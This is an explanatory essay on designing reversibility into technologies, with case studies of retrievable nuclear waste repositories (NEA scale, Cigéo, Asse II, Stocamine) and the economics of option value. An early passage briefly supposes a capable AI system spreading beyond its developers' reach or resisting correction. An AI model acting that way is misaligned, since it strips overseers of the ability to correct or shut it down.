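# Reversibility designed into other technologies: retrievable nuclear waste, phased drug approval and adaptive management

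## What makes a deployment reversible

Reversibility is the ability to change or go back on a decision. Engineers, regulators and resource managers have tried to secure it for nuclear waste repositories, cancer drugs, dams and software updates. In each case, a technology that proves harmful after release can be taken back only if a reversal option is already in place. A reversal option is the combined technical, legal and financial means of taking back a deployment after it has begun.

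People who worry about advanced AI ask what makes a deployment reversible because they think some errors may leave no chance to try again. A sufficiently capable system might spread beyond its developers' reach or resist correction, and a society that depended on it might be unable to switch it off. In those cases, any means of withdrawing the system would have to be in place before release.

Testing a technology beforehand does not remove the need for reversibility, because some effects build up over decades or arise from interactions that no laboratory reproduces. People learn about these effects only from use. *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Delft, starts from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's view that introducing a new technology amounts to a social experiment. Van de Poel lists sixteen conditions for running such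 an experiment responsibly, and several concern experiments that go wrong. The experimenter must keep the set-up flexible, contain the risks as far as is reasonable, be able and willing to stop, and reverse any harm or else compensate for it.

### Revoking, stopping and undoing

People use "taking something back" to describe three different acts. Revoking a decision means withdrawing the permission or instruction behind it. A parent can revoke the loan of the family car by phoning the teenager who borrowed it, even while the car is still on the motorway. Stopping an activity means ending the activity itself, as when a householder turns off the tap on an overflowing bath. Undoing the effects means restoring what the activity damaged, such as by drying out and replastering the ceiling below the bath.

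Stopping an activity, withdrawing permission for it and removing what is already in use can each happen without the others. A factory can halt production, keep its licence and start again next month. A regulator can revoke a product's approval without removing the product from people's cupboards. Stopping can also cause damage. If large-scale solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) ended suddenly, temperatures would rise rapidly.

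Bergen calls a technology fully reversible when a society can stop its further development and deployment and also undo its undesirable outcomes. Both abilities depend on people working within particular institutions, so the same reactor design may be more reversible in one country than in another. Bergen ranks four ways of undoing harm by how close they come to the ideal of starting over. In the case of a polluted lake, remediation would remove the source of the pollution and let the lake flush itself clean. Reconstruction would also remove the source, but people would have to dredge and restock the lake. Containment would leave the pollution in place and keep people away from it, and compensation would pay the fishermen. The last two can only loosely be called undoing, and Bergen warns against counting compensation by itself as added reversibility.

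The ability to stop and the ability to undo can also conflict. Bergen's example is partitioning and transmutation, a process under development that would separate out long-lived nuclear waste and shorten the time it stays dangerous. It would go further towards eliminating the waste than burial does, but it needs expensive infrastructure that a country might then find hard to abandon. More generally, a technology needs some stability to work at all, and the more firmly people establish it, the harder it becomes to reverse. Bergen concludes that full reversibility is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the choice is how reversible to make a technology.

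Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, measures how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, which changes with time. Verbruggen defines reversibility more broadly, as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". Its degrees range from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. The degree depends on the cost of revoking, how long the impacts last and whether a substitute is acceptable. Most people would accept a replacement for a burned-down bus shelter, but far fewer would accept one for a medieval church.

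Sunstein notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. Judging reversibility by function helps with this puzzle. A replacement ceiling isn't the original, but if it is sound, it does the same job. This test doesn't settle every case, because people can disagree about what the job was. For example, a replanted forest may look like the old one but differ from it ecologically.

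### What a reversal option is worth

Economists gave the value of keeping a choice open an exact form in 1974, in papers by Claude Henry and by Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. As Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set the model out, a decision maker must either develop or preserve a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The second-period benefits are uncertain at first, and the decision maker learns them just before the second choice. Write P for the later benefit of preserving and D for the later benefit of developing. For someone who preserves the land in the first period, the option value is then

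E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

where E means the probability-weighted average. The left-hand term is the average result of choosing after the facts are in, and the right-hand term is the result of choosing now on the basis of averages. The difference is never negative, since a person who learns first can always make the choice they would have made anyway. The argument does not assume any dislike of risk.

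The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives figures for a forest. Preserving it is worth 320 in total if its ecological services turn out to be valuable and 60 if they do not, while waiting one period and then clearing it for farmland is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, someone who has to fix the whole plan today does best to preserve the forest, for an expected value of 190. Someone who can wait to find out will preserve it in the good case and clear it in the bad one, for an expected value of 230. Being able to decide later is therefore worth the difference, 40, but only if the decision-maker learns how valuable the services are before the forest is cleared and is still free to act on it.

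Henry's version, the "irreversibility effect", is the behavioural claim that a rational agent who expects better information before later choices will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested this on experimental subjects in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* and found strong support. It is less clear how much the effect matters in practice. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. It also reports a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, where the implied cost of committing immediately instead of learning for another year was more than 75 percent of what respondents would pay on average.

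These models favour waiting, which is a weakness when they are applied to new technologies. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. That may be fair for a forest, which scientists can study while it stands, but much of what people learn about a drug or a machine comes only from using it. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the argument for waiting can disappear in the extreme case where only an irreversible commitment yields new information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. A reversible release produces the evidence without the whole commitment.

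A small calculation shows how good the reversal has to be. Suppose a deployment gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 50 with probability 0.2. Its expected value is 8 − 10 = −2, so nobody should go ahead. Now add a reversal that always works and cuts the loss from 50 to 10. The expected value becomes 8 − 2 = 6, and the deployment is worth making. If the reversal works only with probability q, it saves 40 in the bad case a fraction q of the time, and the value is

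−2 + 8q − c,

where c is the cost of keeping the option in working order. With no upkeep, the reversal must work more than a quarter of the time to justify the deployment. With an upkeep of 1, it must work more than three times in eight.

Delay and false alarms both lower the expected value. If the reversal comes so late that it cuts the loss only to 40, the expected value is zero even when the reversal never fails, because too much of the damage remains after the activity stops. Any upkeep then makes the value negative. If the people in charge also withdraw harmless deployments with probability f, and each such withdrawal forfeits the gain of 10, the expected value falls by 8f. Then q has to exceed f by more than 0.25 for the expected value to be positive, and a reversal that is equally likely in good and bad cases is worth nothing.

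The calculation also shows why people worry so much about errors that allow no second try. If a harm removes the means of reversing it, q is zero for that harm, no matter how well the option works against lesser harms.

### Collingridge's dilemma

All this assumes that someone learns of the harm while reversal is still practical. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that this usually happens. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design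 and use, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later, when these effects were easy to see, they were very hard to change.

A technology becomes harder to control as other things develop around it, because changing it then means changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe an example from energy supply. Planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as a result. A technology can become entrenched even without a working product. Bergen argues that deep burial became locked in as the American answer to high-level nuclear waste, although the country had no operating repository for civil waste, because decades of research money, legislation and official commitment had left the alternatives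 undeveloped.

Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage and costs little to fix. Genus and Stirling explain that in practice this favours many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs, and maintaining several technical options at once. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure are warning signs that a decision will be hard to correct. These features often make a technology cheaper to run at scale, so keeping it flexible can mean giving up some of those savings.

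Croy objects that a developer can't spend everything on detecting and correcting errors, and that deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how frequent and severe the errors will be. Collingridge had said that nobody can know either of these things early in a technology's development. If he was right, his advice gives no guidance when it should matter most. Croy therefore settles for a weaker rule, that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct.

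The worked example partly supports Croy, since computing the threshold of a quarter requires the probability of 0.2 and the loss of 50. But those are rough quantities that a person can estimate without knowing what form the harm will take. Genus and Stirling similarly defend Collingridge by arguing that experience with similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even without knowledge of the particular technology. For example, a planner in 1908 who could not have predicted smog from cars might still have noticed how hard it was to move a railway.

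### The working parts of a reversal option

Whether a reversal works depends on six things, which different people usually control. Access is the physical or technical ability to reach what was deployed, such as a canister underground or a program on a customer's machine. Evidence is information that arrives after release and shows harm or a failure to deliver the promised benefit. Authority is the legal power to order a withdrawal, held by someone willing to use it. Money pays for monitoring, the withdrawal and any replacement. There must also be time to do all this before the harm is done or the means of reversal decay. Finally, the default determines whether permission continues or ends if nobody acts.

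The first five must all hold, and that can be unlikely even when each is fairly likely on its own. If each holds three times in four, independently of the rest, all five hold together with probability 0.75⁵, or about 0.24, just under the quarter that the deployment in the example needed. If each holds nine times in ten, the probability is 0.59 and the deployment is comfortably worth making. These figures are only a rough guide because real failures are seldom independent. An agency that loses its budget, for example, tends to lose its monitoring as well.

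If a permission lapses unless someone renews it, a timid or distracted authority ends the deployment by doing nothing, whereas the same inaction would prevent a reversal if the permission continued until withdrawn. If this change removes the authority from the chain, the four remaining links hold with probability 0.32, and the deployment's value becomes slightly positive, at about 0.5 before upkeep. But inaction will also end some good deployments. False alarms subtract 8f from the value, so the gain disappears once more than about one in fifteen harmless deployments lapses.

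## Designing repositories so that waste can be taken out again

Planners of nuclear waste repositories have argued since the late 1970s over how easy it should be to retrieve the waste. The question is awkward because the barriers that contain the waste also block access to it.

The waste is mostly spent reactor fuel, or the highly radioactive residue from reprocessing it. A deep repository is a mine built to hold this waste several hundred metres down in granite, clay or salt. Shafts or ramps lead to a level network of tunnels, and disposal cells, which can be vaults, chambers or boreholes, branch off the tunnels. Each package (the waste and its container) goes into a cell. Workers then fill the empty space in the cells, and later the tunnels, with backfill, which often contains bentonite, a clay that swells when wet and slows the movement of water. They seal off the filled sections and,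 at closure, the shafts and ramps.

A closed repository is meant to be passively safe, meaning that it needs no further human action, so regulators must judge its safety on the assumption that nobody will monitor or repair it. Retrievability, the ability to take waste back out by means foreseen in the design, can be provided in addition to passive safety but not in place of it. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, set out this priority in *Reversibility and Retrievability (R&R) for the Deep Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2011), the final report of a four-year project involving 15 countries. Owners who intend to reuse the material should put it in a store rather than a repository, and nobody may use the possibility of retrieval to excuse a weak safety case.

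### The retrievability scale

The NEA project produced a scale with six stages, which is easiest to follow with a single package.

In stage 1 the waste package sits in an interim store, where staff guard and maintain it and can take it out at any time. Stage 2 begins when workers move it into a disposal cell under hundreds of metres of rock. Staff still have to monitor and manage the cell, and they can retrieve the package by reversing the emplacement steps.

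In stage 3, workers backfill or seal the cell. The fill steadies the rock and limits the flow of water, but a retrieval crew would have to dig through it. The access tunnel still needs ventilation and upkeep until stage 4, when workers fill it too. A crew would then have to re-excavate the tunnel to reach the package. In stage 5, workers close the whole repository, so retrieval would require new shafts from the surface and a new plant to receive the waste. By stage 6, in the distant future, the container is breaking down and much of the radioactivity has decayed. People could then recover the waste only by mining it.

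Each step removes a task that some later generation might neglect, but adds work for anyone who later decides to take the waste out. The NEA's diagram of this trade-off has no numbers, so the scale ranks the difficulties but doesn't show how large they are. The agency estimates that, in general, retrieval would cost at least as much as the original disposal.

The NEA regards burial as reversible in principle at every stage, because a repository that works keeps its waste in a small, known space. Nagra, the Swiss waste organisation, calculated that its design would contain the radioactive material completely for 10,000 years or more. But if containers fail early and radioactive material moves into the rock, a crew can dig out the packages but may not recover everything that has escaped. Unless someone finds the fault early, retrieval is therefore least effective against leaks, the harm that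 would most justify it.

### Engineering for access

Retrieval crews need packages they can still grip and lift. Designers can choose thicker walls or metals that resist corrosion, and the lifting points have to last as long as the container. Large packages are hard to handle and may need more shielding, but using small ones means retrieving more of them. Some containers have vents to stop gas building up inside, but radioactive gas can pass through them and contaminate the backfill that a crew would have to remove.

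The package also needs room to move, because a deformed wall or a layer of rust could jam it. Designers therefore leave a clearance and may line the cell. How much support the cell needs depends on the rock. Granite largely supports itself, but the clay formations chosen in France and Switzerland may need rock bolts, steel arches or concrete linings to stay open for long. Salt flows slowly and closes around the containers, especially when they give off heat. This creep has complicated retrieval at two old salt mines, Asse II in Germany and Stocamine in France.

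The most direct way to keep access is to delay backfilling. The operator must then keep ventilating, guarding and repairing the tunnels, and the repository lacks barriers that would limit a leak. As a compromise, workers can fill the cells with material that is easy to remove and leave the tunnels open.

Access is of little use unless someone notices that something is wrong. Instruments can collect a great deal of data while the tunnels are open, but the NEA thinks remote environmental monitoring is unlikely to reveal much about how a deep repository is changing after closure. Evidence of problems therefore becomes scarcer as the waste becomes harder to retrieve. To address this, Switzerland requires a pilot facility, a separate part of the repository that holds a small, representative share of the waste. The operator can backfill the main caverns and keep monitoring the pilot facility, where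 a fault would serve as a warning about the rest.

### Retrieval tests

The Swedish nuclear regulator wanted the country's waste company, SKB, to demonstrate retrieval at full scale before starting detailed investigation of a site. The main doubt concerned the bentonite clay, which swells around a canister and grips it. In 2000, at its Äspö underground laboratory, SKB lowered a full-size canister into a vertical hole in the granite. The hole was lined with bentonite blocks, and the canister held electric heaters in place of fuel. SKB supplied water to the clay and kept the heaters running for about five years. In 2006 workers dug out part of the bentonite for sampling and treated the rest with salt water, which breaks the clay down into a slurry that can be pumped out. They then lifted the canister out.

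The test settled the doubt about the clay, but it covered only stage 3 of the scale, with the tunnel above the hole still open. The canister held nothing radioactive, so the crew could work near it without the shielding and remote handling that real fuel would require. Five years is also a short time for corrosion.

A European project called ESDRED studied two other designs, the French one with horizontal holes in clay and the German one with vertical boreholes in salt. According to the NEA, it confirmed that crews could retrieve the canisters from both. Project engineers pulled a package out of a simulated French disposal cell in 2008.

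Operators have also retrieved real waste. They have twice removed a package from the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a salt repository in New Mexico for long-lived waste from the US weapons programme, because of concerns about quality assurance. An environmental regulator requested the first retrieval, and the operator began the second on its own initiative. These were small jobs in an open repository, but retrievals of this kind are the most likely to happen. The NEA notes in a shorter guide, *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012), that many people regard removing individual packages during operation as part of good practice.

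### What national laws require

No country in the NEA's survey treated retrieval after closure as a basic safety feature. Regulators that required retrievability asked for an argument that retrieval was possible but did not require a demonstration. The requirements differ mainly in how long access must last and when that period begins.

In the United States, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 requires a repository design that allows spent fuel to be retrieved during "an appropriate period of operation" for safety or environmental reasons, or to recover something valuable. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for Yucca Mountain, the proposed site in Nevada, the operator must be able to start retrieving any or all of the waste at any time up to 50 years after emplacement begins. The same deadline covers every package, so one that arrived in year 30 would have only 20 years of assured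 access. The rule has never applied to any buried waste because the repository does not exist. The government moved to abandon Yucca Mountain in 2010.

WIPP comes under a different rule, which requires that most of the waste can still be removed for a reasonable period after disposal. The Environmental Protection Agency explained that removal should be possible but need not be easy or cheap. Under its certificate for WIPP, the agency can also order the Department of Energy to retrieve waste, and the department must do so as far as is practicable.

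Swiss law requires that retrieval be possible "without great effort" until the repository is closed. Germany's Site Selection Act of 2017 requires that retrieval, defined as planned removal, remain possible throughout the operating phase, and that recovery, defined as unplanned removal, remain possible for 500 years after closure. No tunnels would be open by then, so the 500-year requirement mainly affects the containers and the records.

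A 2006 French law requires repositories to be reversible for at least 100 years, and a 2016 law defined reversibility. Anccli, an umbrella body for the local committees that monitor French nuclear sites, sets out the legal text in *Les revues de réversibilité* (2025). Each generation must be able either to continue building and operating the repository or to reassess and change earlier choices. The operator has to build gradually, keep the design adaptable and run the site flexibly. It must also be able to recover waste packages, but only for a period that fits the plan for closing the repository.

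A Finnish government decision of 1999 required canisters to remain retrievable after closure, but the decree that replaced it in 2008 dropped the requirement. The condition survived in the government's separate decision in principle on the repository. This probably explains why the NEA's 2011 report calls retrievability a statutory requirement in one passage and says in another that it is absent from legislation. The change made little physical difference, because Finnish planners thought canisters could be retrieved from their design, which used copper canisters in hard rock, without special measures. Finland granted the repository an operating licence on 22 October 2026, which Andra, the French waste agency, called a world first in *Finlande : l'autorisation d'exploiter le stockage géologique profond, une première mondiale* (2026).

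Canadian law does not require waste to be retrievable. In 1998 a federal review panel found that an earlier disposal plan lacked public acceptance, partly because many people wanted better provision for monitoring and retrieval. In 2007 the government adopted a new plan, Adaptive Phased Management, which makes retrievability a fundamental feature both before and after closure. Finland's experience suggests that a later government may not keep such a commitment, even if an earlier one wrote it into the rules.

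### Cigéo

France's planned repository, Cigéo, would hold about 83,000 cubic metres of waste in clay 500 metres underground near Bure, in the east of the country. In January 2023, Andra applied for permission to create it. ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority, completed its technical examination in 2025 and published an opinion. The Académie des technologies, which supports the project, called the opinion favourable in *L'avis favorable de l'ASNR à la création de Cigeo est une étape* (2026).

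A public inquiry followed from May to July 2026 and drew 3,166 contributions, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). The five commissioners gave the application a favourable opinion in August, with two reservations. They wanted Parliament to have more control over the pilot phase, particularly over its limits in time and space, and their other reservation concerned the follow-up reviews of reversibility. By mid-September the government had not authorised the project. Amblard and Salmon (2026), a deputy and a senator who assessed the application for Parliament in *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*, thought it could be authorised in 2027.

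| Decision | Expected date | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to create the repository | Possibly 2027 | The government, by decree |
| Pilot operation with radioactive packages | About 2050 | ASNR |
| Conditions for continuing after the pilot phase | After about five years of emplacement | Parliament, by a new law |
| Full operation | After that law | ASNR, which may not approve a repository that fails to guarantee reversibility |
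| Final closure | About 2150 | Parliament, by a new law |

Until 2016, Parliament had to pass a law before the government could give the first of these permissions. The 2016 law moved the vote to the end of the pilot phase, so Parliament will vote after radioactive packages have been placed underground. Amblard and Salmon expect the first high-level packages only from 2080. If they are right, the vote will come about 25 years too early to draw on experience with the most radioactive waste.

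The operator must also hold reviews of reversibility at least every five years. The Anccli working group proposes holding the first around 2028. The reviews would inform Parliament's decisions but could not themselves stop anything. The group wants each review to state plainly what people can no longer undo. It has also asked what it would cost to recover packages from different parts of the repository, and where recovered packages would go if Cigéo could not take them back.

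Nobody normally pays for a large retrieval in advance. The NEA's guide describes it as a new activity, with its own licence, that would be funded only when someone decided to go ahead. In March 2026 the French state set Cigéo's reference cost at €33.36 billion, up from the €25 billion it had adopted in 2016. The waste producers have to cover this from their long-term provisions. If the NEA's estimate holds for Cigéo, emptying the repository would cost a later government at least as much again.

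### The dispute over keeping access

Supporters of retrievability argue that later generations will know more than the present one and may want different things. They might find a better treatment for the waste, or a use for the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel. The *Rapport de la Commission d'enquête sur la sureté et la sécurité*, from a French parliamentary inquiry into nuclear installations, records Pierre-Franck Chevet, a former head of the safety authority, as saying that nothing ruled out a new technology emerging within a hundred years or so. Supporters also point out that a crew can correct ordinary mistakes, such as a badly made package, while the tunnels are open.

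Critics reply that the generation that produced the waste should finish disposing of it. Keeping a repository open exposes more workers to radiation and rockfalls, and it requires later generations to pay for upkeep and make decisions about a problem they did not create. Supporters answer that each generation remains free to close the repository, but the NEA concedes that having to make that choice is itself a burden. The burden is smaller when less of the repository stays open, so an operator can reduce it by sealing cells as they fill.

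A repository design that makes waste easier to retrieve also makes it easier to steal. Spent fuel contains plutonium, so international inspectors must keep track of it until it is practicably irretrievable, and easier retrieval prolongs the need for inspections and guards. The records that inspectors require would also help a retrieval crew, which saves some effort, but the conflict remains because inspectors want the material to stay out of reach.

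Critics worry more about political collapse. If war or bankruptcy drove the operator away before closure, the repository would be left with open tunnels and missing seals. At Cigéo, final closure requires a new law, so the repository stays open if Parliament does nothing. This protects the ability to retrieve the waste, but it also prolongs dependence on maintenance. Supporters reply that sealed sections must be safe without retrieval, even while work continues elsewhere. This limits the damage from abandonment if the operator seals sections promptly, but prompt sealing gives up some of the easy access that retrievability was supposed to provide.

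Critics also suspect that the promise of retrieval is meant to win consent. Local people may accept a repository because the waste can come out again, but after a century or so retrieval will be a huge mining project, while the waste stays dangerous for several hundred thousand years. The NEA's reasoning gives this suspicion some support. It describes retrievability as a way to reduce the risk that a project will not go ahead, and expects some of the public demand for it to fade as people become familiar with the technology.

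The NEA replies that planners must tell the public from the start that flexibility declines with time. Participants at its 2010 conference in Reims concluded that reversibility was less about reversing decisions than about letting people continue to take part in them. On this view, the promise of reversibility can expire as long as people know when it will and can vote before then. Cigéo's planned laws on continued operation and closure would give them such votes. But a vote against continuing would have little effect without money to retrieve the waste and somewhere to put it, and French planners have not yet shown that a future Parliament would have either.

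## Getting waste out of Asse II and Stocamine

Asse II, a former salt mine in the German state of Lower Saxony, holds radioactive waste. The people who filled it made no provision for taking the waste out, but German law now requires its removal. Stocamine, in Alsace, holds toxic industrial waste in salt galleries beneath a former potash mine. The French authorities licensed it on condition that the waste could be removed, but workers are now sealing most of the waste in.

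### Creep and water

Waste planners favour salt because it is dry. As long as no water gets in, nothing can dissolve the waste and carry it towards the surface. But salt also creeps under the weight of the rock above it, so in an open gallery the roof sags, the walls move together and the pillars crack. Miners can cut the salt back and bolt the roof, but they have to keep doing so for as long as people need access. Asse II has more than 12 kilometres of tunnels to maintain. Workers there hauled out 22,450 tonnes of salt between 2019 and 2026 after cutting back tunnels and clearing loose rock, according to *Projektleistungsbericht 2017* (2026), a progress report by BGE, the state-owned company that runs the mine.

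The creep that traps waste packages also helps to contain them, because it closes the gaps through which water could move. Water does most harm if it arrives before those gaps have closed. *Site de StocaMine* (2025), a note by Ineris, the French institute for industrial risks, explains how this could happen at Stocamine. Groundwater would seep down the 15 old mine shafts, which will let water through even after they are filled. It would flood the lowest workings first, then reach the waste and dissolve part of it. Meanwhile, the creeping salt would keep squeezing the flooded workings and push brine back up the shafts into the bottom of the Alsace aquifer, one of Europe's largest groundwater reserves.

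The salt will expel much less brine if the workings have nearly closed before they flood than if they are still wide open. A barrier that eventually leaks can therefore still prevent most of the brine from being expelled, as long as it holds the water back for several centuries.

### Asse II

Between 1967 and 1978, workers put about 47,000 cubic metres of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste into 13 chambers of the Asse II mine, 511 to 750 metres underground. The members of parliament whose questions prompted the German government's *Fortgang, Kostenentwicklung und Verwaltungssteuerung bei der Rückholung der radioaktiven Abfälle* (2026) put the total at about 126,000 drums. Salt water from the overlying rock has been entering the mine through its southern flank since 1988, according to BGE's *On the trail of salt water* (2026). The flow is modest, at around 12 cubic metres a day,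 but a 2009 safety review could not rule out an uncontrollable increase.

The Federal Office for Radiation Protection had taken over the mine at the start of that year. Until then, Asse II had been moving towards closure under ordinary mining law, and its operator had spent very little on upkeep. A 2013 law, known as Lex Asse, requires the operator to close the mine without delay, but only after removing the waste. BGE took over this duty in 2017.

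The old tunnels beside the chambers are now too damaged to use for access. Because of rock movement and years of low spending, the mine needs a new shaft, as a closed repository would on the NEA's retrievability scale, but it lacks the safety of a proper closure.

### The plan for retrieving the drums

BGE plans to sink a new shaft, Asse 5, east of the present site and build a retrieval mine that connects it to the old workings. It submitted the first licence application, which covers the shaft and this connection, on 30 June 2025 (BGE 2025). The application was incomplete, so the six-month deadline for a decision has not begun. Fresh air will enter through an old shaft and leave through the new one and an 80-metre chimney. BGE expects retrieval to release more radioactive material into the air than the mine does now, but within legal limits.

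Remotely operated machines will then secure the roof of a chamber, grip the packages and lift them out. BGE has been testing an excavator and several kinds of drum grab. It plans to apply first for a chamber at 511 metres that holds 1,301 drums, nearly all of them intermediate-level waste. Just getting a camera into this chamber took seven years. BGE applied for permission in 2018, then had to install a new air filter and meet the regulators' other conditions, and looked inside in November 2025.

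BGE will also need somewhere to put the drums. It wants to build a treatment plant and an interim store at the surface near the mine, but by June 2026 it had bought only about half the land, and a local landowners' association had still not agreed to sell.

The government's schedule of March 2026, together with BGE's estimate for the shaft, gives the following dates.

| Step | Target |
|---|---|
| Apply to retrieve intermediate-level waste from 511 metres | Autumn 2027 |
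| Apply to retrieve waste from 725 metres | Early 2029 |
| Clear the site for the new shaft | Early 2031 |
| Apply to build the treatment plant and interim store | Early 2033 |
| Apply for the retrieval mine | Early 2034 |
| Have the hoist in the new shaft ready | 2039 |
| Begin retrieval | No date |

Until April 2026, BGE was still promising to begin retrieval in 2033. Retrieval will now start some time after 2039. BGE explained the delay in *Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval* (2026). Miners cannot start on the retrieval mine or bring in the machines until the hoist works, so any delay to the shaft delays retrieval. The geology around the shaft turned out to be harder than BGE had expected, and exploration started late because acquiring the land took so long. BGE had also set the 2033 date in a 2020 outline plan, before it knew in detail which steps could run in parallel.

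BGE had estimated that the work before retrieval would cost about €4.7 billion, plus or minus 30 percent, including keeping the mine open and preparing for a flood. That estimate assumed retrieval would start in 2033. The project cost €191 million in 2025 and had a budget of €269 million for 2026, so several more years of preparation will add substantially to the cost. The German government gives no total for retrieval and closure because nobody has designed the retrieval in enough detail to price it.

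### Keeping brine away from the waste

All of this depends on controlling the brine until at least the 2040s. From 1996 miners caught most of it on a liner at 658 metres, well above most of the waste, and pumped it to the surface. Early in 2024 brine stopped reaching the liner. A few weeks later more appeared at 725 metres, where it could run down into the chambers below. On its way to that level it had picked up mercury from old backfill and its chemical composition had changed, so BGE's back-up disposal contractor could no longer accept it.

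For two years the miners drilled to find the brine, but the flow kept shifting. They also dug out about 1,200 cubic metres of gravel above the liner, propping up the roof as they went. On 9 March 2026 they exposed the fissure the brine was running through. BGE's *Asse II mine* (2026) described the new collection equipment as provisional, but it was catching about 12.5 cubic metres of brine a day, close to the old rate.

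A much larger inflow would be harder to deal with. BGE's emergency plan allows for disposing of up to 500 cubic metres of brine a day, about forty times the usual amount, but the company has found nowhere to send it. It withdrew an application to discharge brine into the Elbe, and its plans for the North Sea met legal objections. It asked many companies to put the brine into mines, underground stores or boreholes, and all of them refused.

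Since 2017 workers have also poured about 142,000 cubic metres of concrete into the mine's cavities. Some of it forms barriers that separate the waste chambers from the rest of the mine. BGE wants these precautions in place before retrieval begins, because they would limit the damage from a flood. They also close off more of the old workings, so retrieval depends even more on the new shaft.

If an inflow got out of control, BGE would fill selected chambers, flood the mine with a prepared solution and seal the shafts, which would presumably end the retrieval. Since 2017, BGE has been revising the criteria for deciding that control has been lost, and in 2026 an expert commission was reviewing its latest draft.

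### Stocamine's permit and the fire

In February 1997 the prefect of Haut-Rhin, the state's representative in the département, authorised a reversible underground store at Wittelsheim, near Mulhouse. The permit ran for 30 years and allowed up to 320,000 tonnes of waste. The store took waste containing mercury, arsenic, chromium or cyanide that was too dangerous for any surface landfill in France. *Les Mines de potasse d'Alsace (MDPA) et le devenir du site Stocamine* (2024), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, traces what happened next.

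Deliveries to Stocamine began in 1999. On 10 September 2002 a fire broke out in storage block 15 and poisoned 76 people. Investigators traced the fire to waste that the permit banned. Staff had raised doubts about the load, but the director had intervened personally and the normal checks had not worked. Deliveries never resumed, which left about 44,000 tonnes of waste underground. Even the most ambitious official plans for removal have left the burnt waste in block 15.

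The law originally required the operator to remove the waste when its permit expired in 2027. In 2004 Parliament allowed the state to extend such a permit indefinitely once deliveries had stopped for a year. Reversibility then depended on the government choosing removal, and the government took a decade to settle on a plan. In 2011 ten of the twelve experts on an official committee recommended removing the waste that contained mercury and sealing in the rest. Ministers adopted this plan at the end of 2012, reopened the question in 2013 after local protests, and in 2014 decided to remove up to 93 percent of the mercury.

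### The partial removal

The work lasted from November 2014 until the end of 2017. MDPA, the state-owned potash company responsible for the site, took out about 2,400 tonnes of waste at a cost of about €45 million. The mercury waste went to another salt mine, at Sondershausen in Germany. The operation removed 24.4 of the store's 25.7 tonnes of mercury, along with some pesticide waste. About 42,000 tonnes of waste stayed behind. According to figures published by the Autorité environnementale (2022), the French environmental authority, this included nearly all the arsenic and lead.

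Conditions underground were worse than planners had expected. Slabs were coming away from the gallery roofs, so crews had to reinforce the roofs. They also had to repack every drum, whatever its condition, to meet transport rules, and protect themselves against dust, asbestos and fire. Progress was so slow that MDPA studied lowering the mercury target to 63 or even 42 percent.

New checks saved the plan by showing that the store held about 26 tonnes of mercury, not the 50 estimated earlier, so crews could meet the target by moving fewer packages. If the earlier estimate had been too low instead, they might have failed.

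### Sealing or removal

MDPA plans to build twelve concrete barriers around the remaining waste, pack salt on either side of each, and fill the empty galleries. Many local politicians, residents and environmental groups want the waste removed instead. In the 2023 public inquiry, 98 percent of participants opposed unlimited storage, according to the Tribunal administratif de Strasbourg (2025), the court that ruled on the plan.

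The danger that removal poses to workers is a large part of the case for sealing. Consultants from Antea and Tractebel reported in 2020 that every option involving further removal carried a high risk to workers. Two years later, MDPA's staff warned that they would refuse to work if the state ordered them to take the waste out. The consultants also estimated that removing everything outside block 15 would cost €456 million, compared with €128 million for sealing alone.

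Opponents reply that machines could do the work, as BGE plans at Asse II. The Tribunal administratif de Strasbourg found that existing robots could help explore or monitor a deep store but could not yet carry out a complex removal. The audit court noted that the two mines differ in geology, waste and layout. Asse II is also a weak precedent because BGE is still testing its machines and will need a new shaft to bring them in.

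The dispute over pollution is mostly about how far to trust the models. Ineris calculates that, with the barriers in place and most of the mercury removed, less than one cubic metre of possibly polluted brine a year would reach the aquifer, which holds about 35 billion cubic metres of water. Peak mercury levels there would be at most a tenth of the drinking-water limit. The Strasbourg judgment cites a worse case, in which mercury exceeds the limit in a patch about 105 metres long and 50 metres wide near one shaft. Ineris also found that handling and transport would account for most of the health impact of removal, and concluded that it was best to move as little waste as possible.

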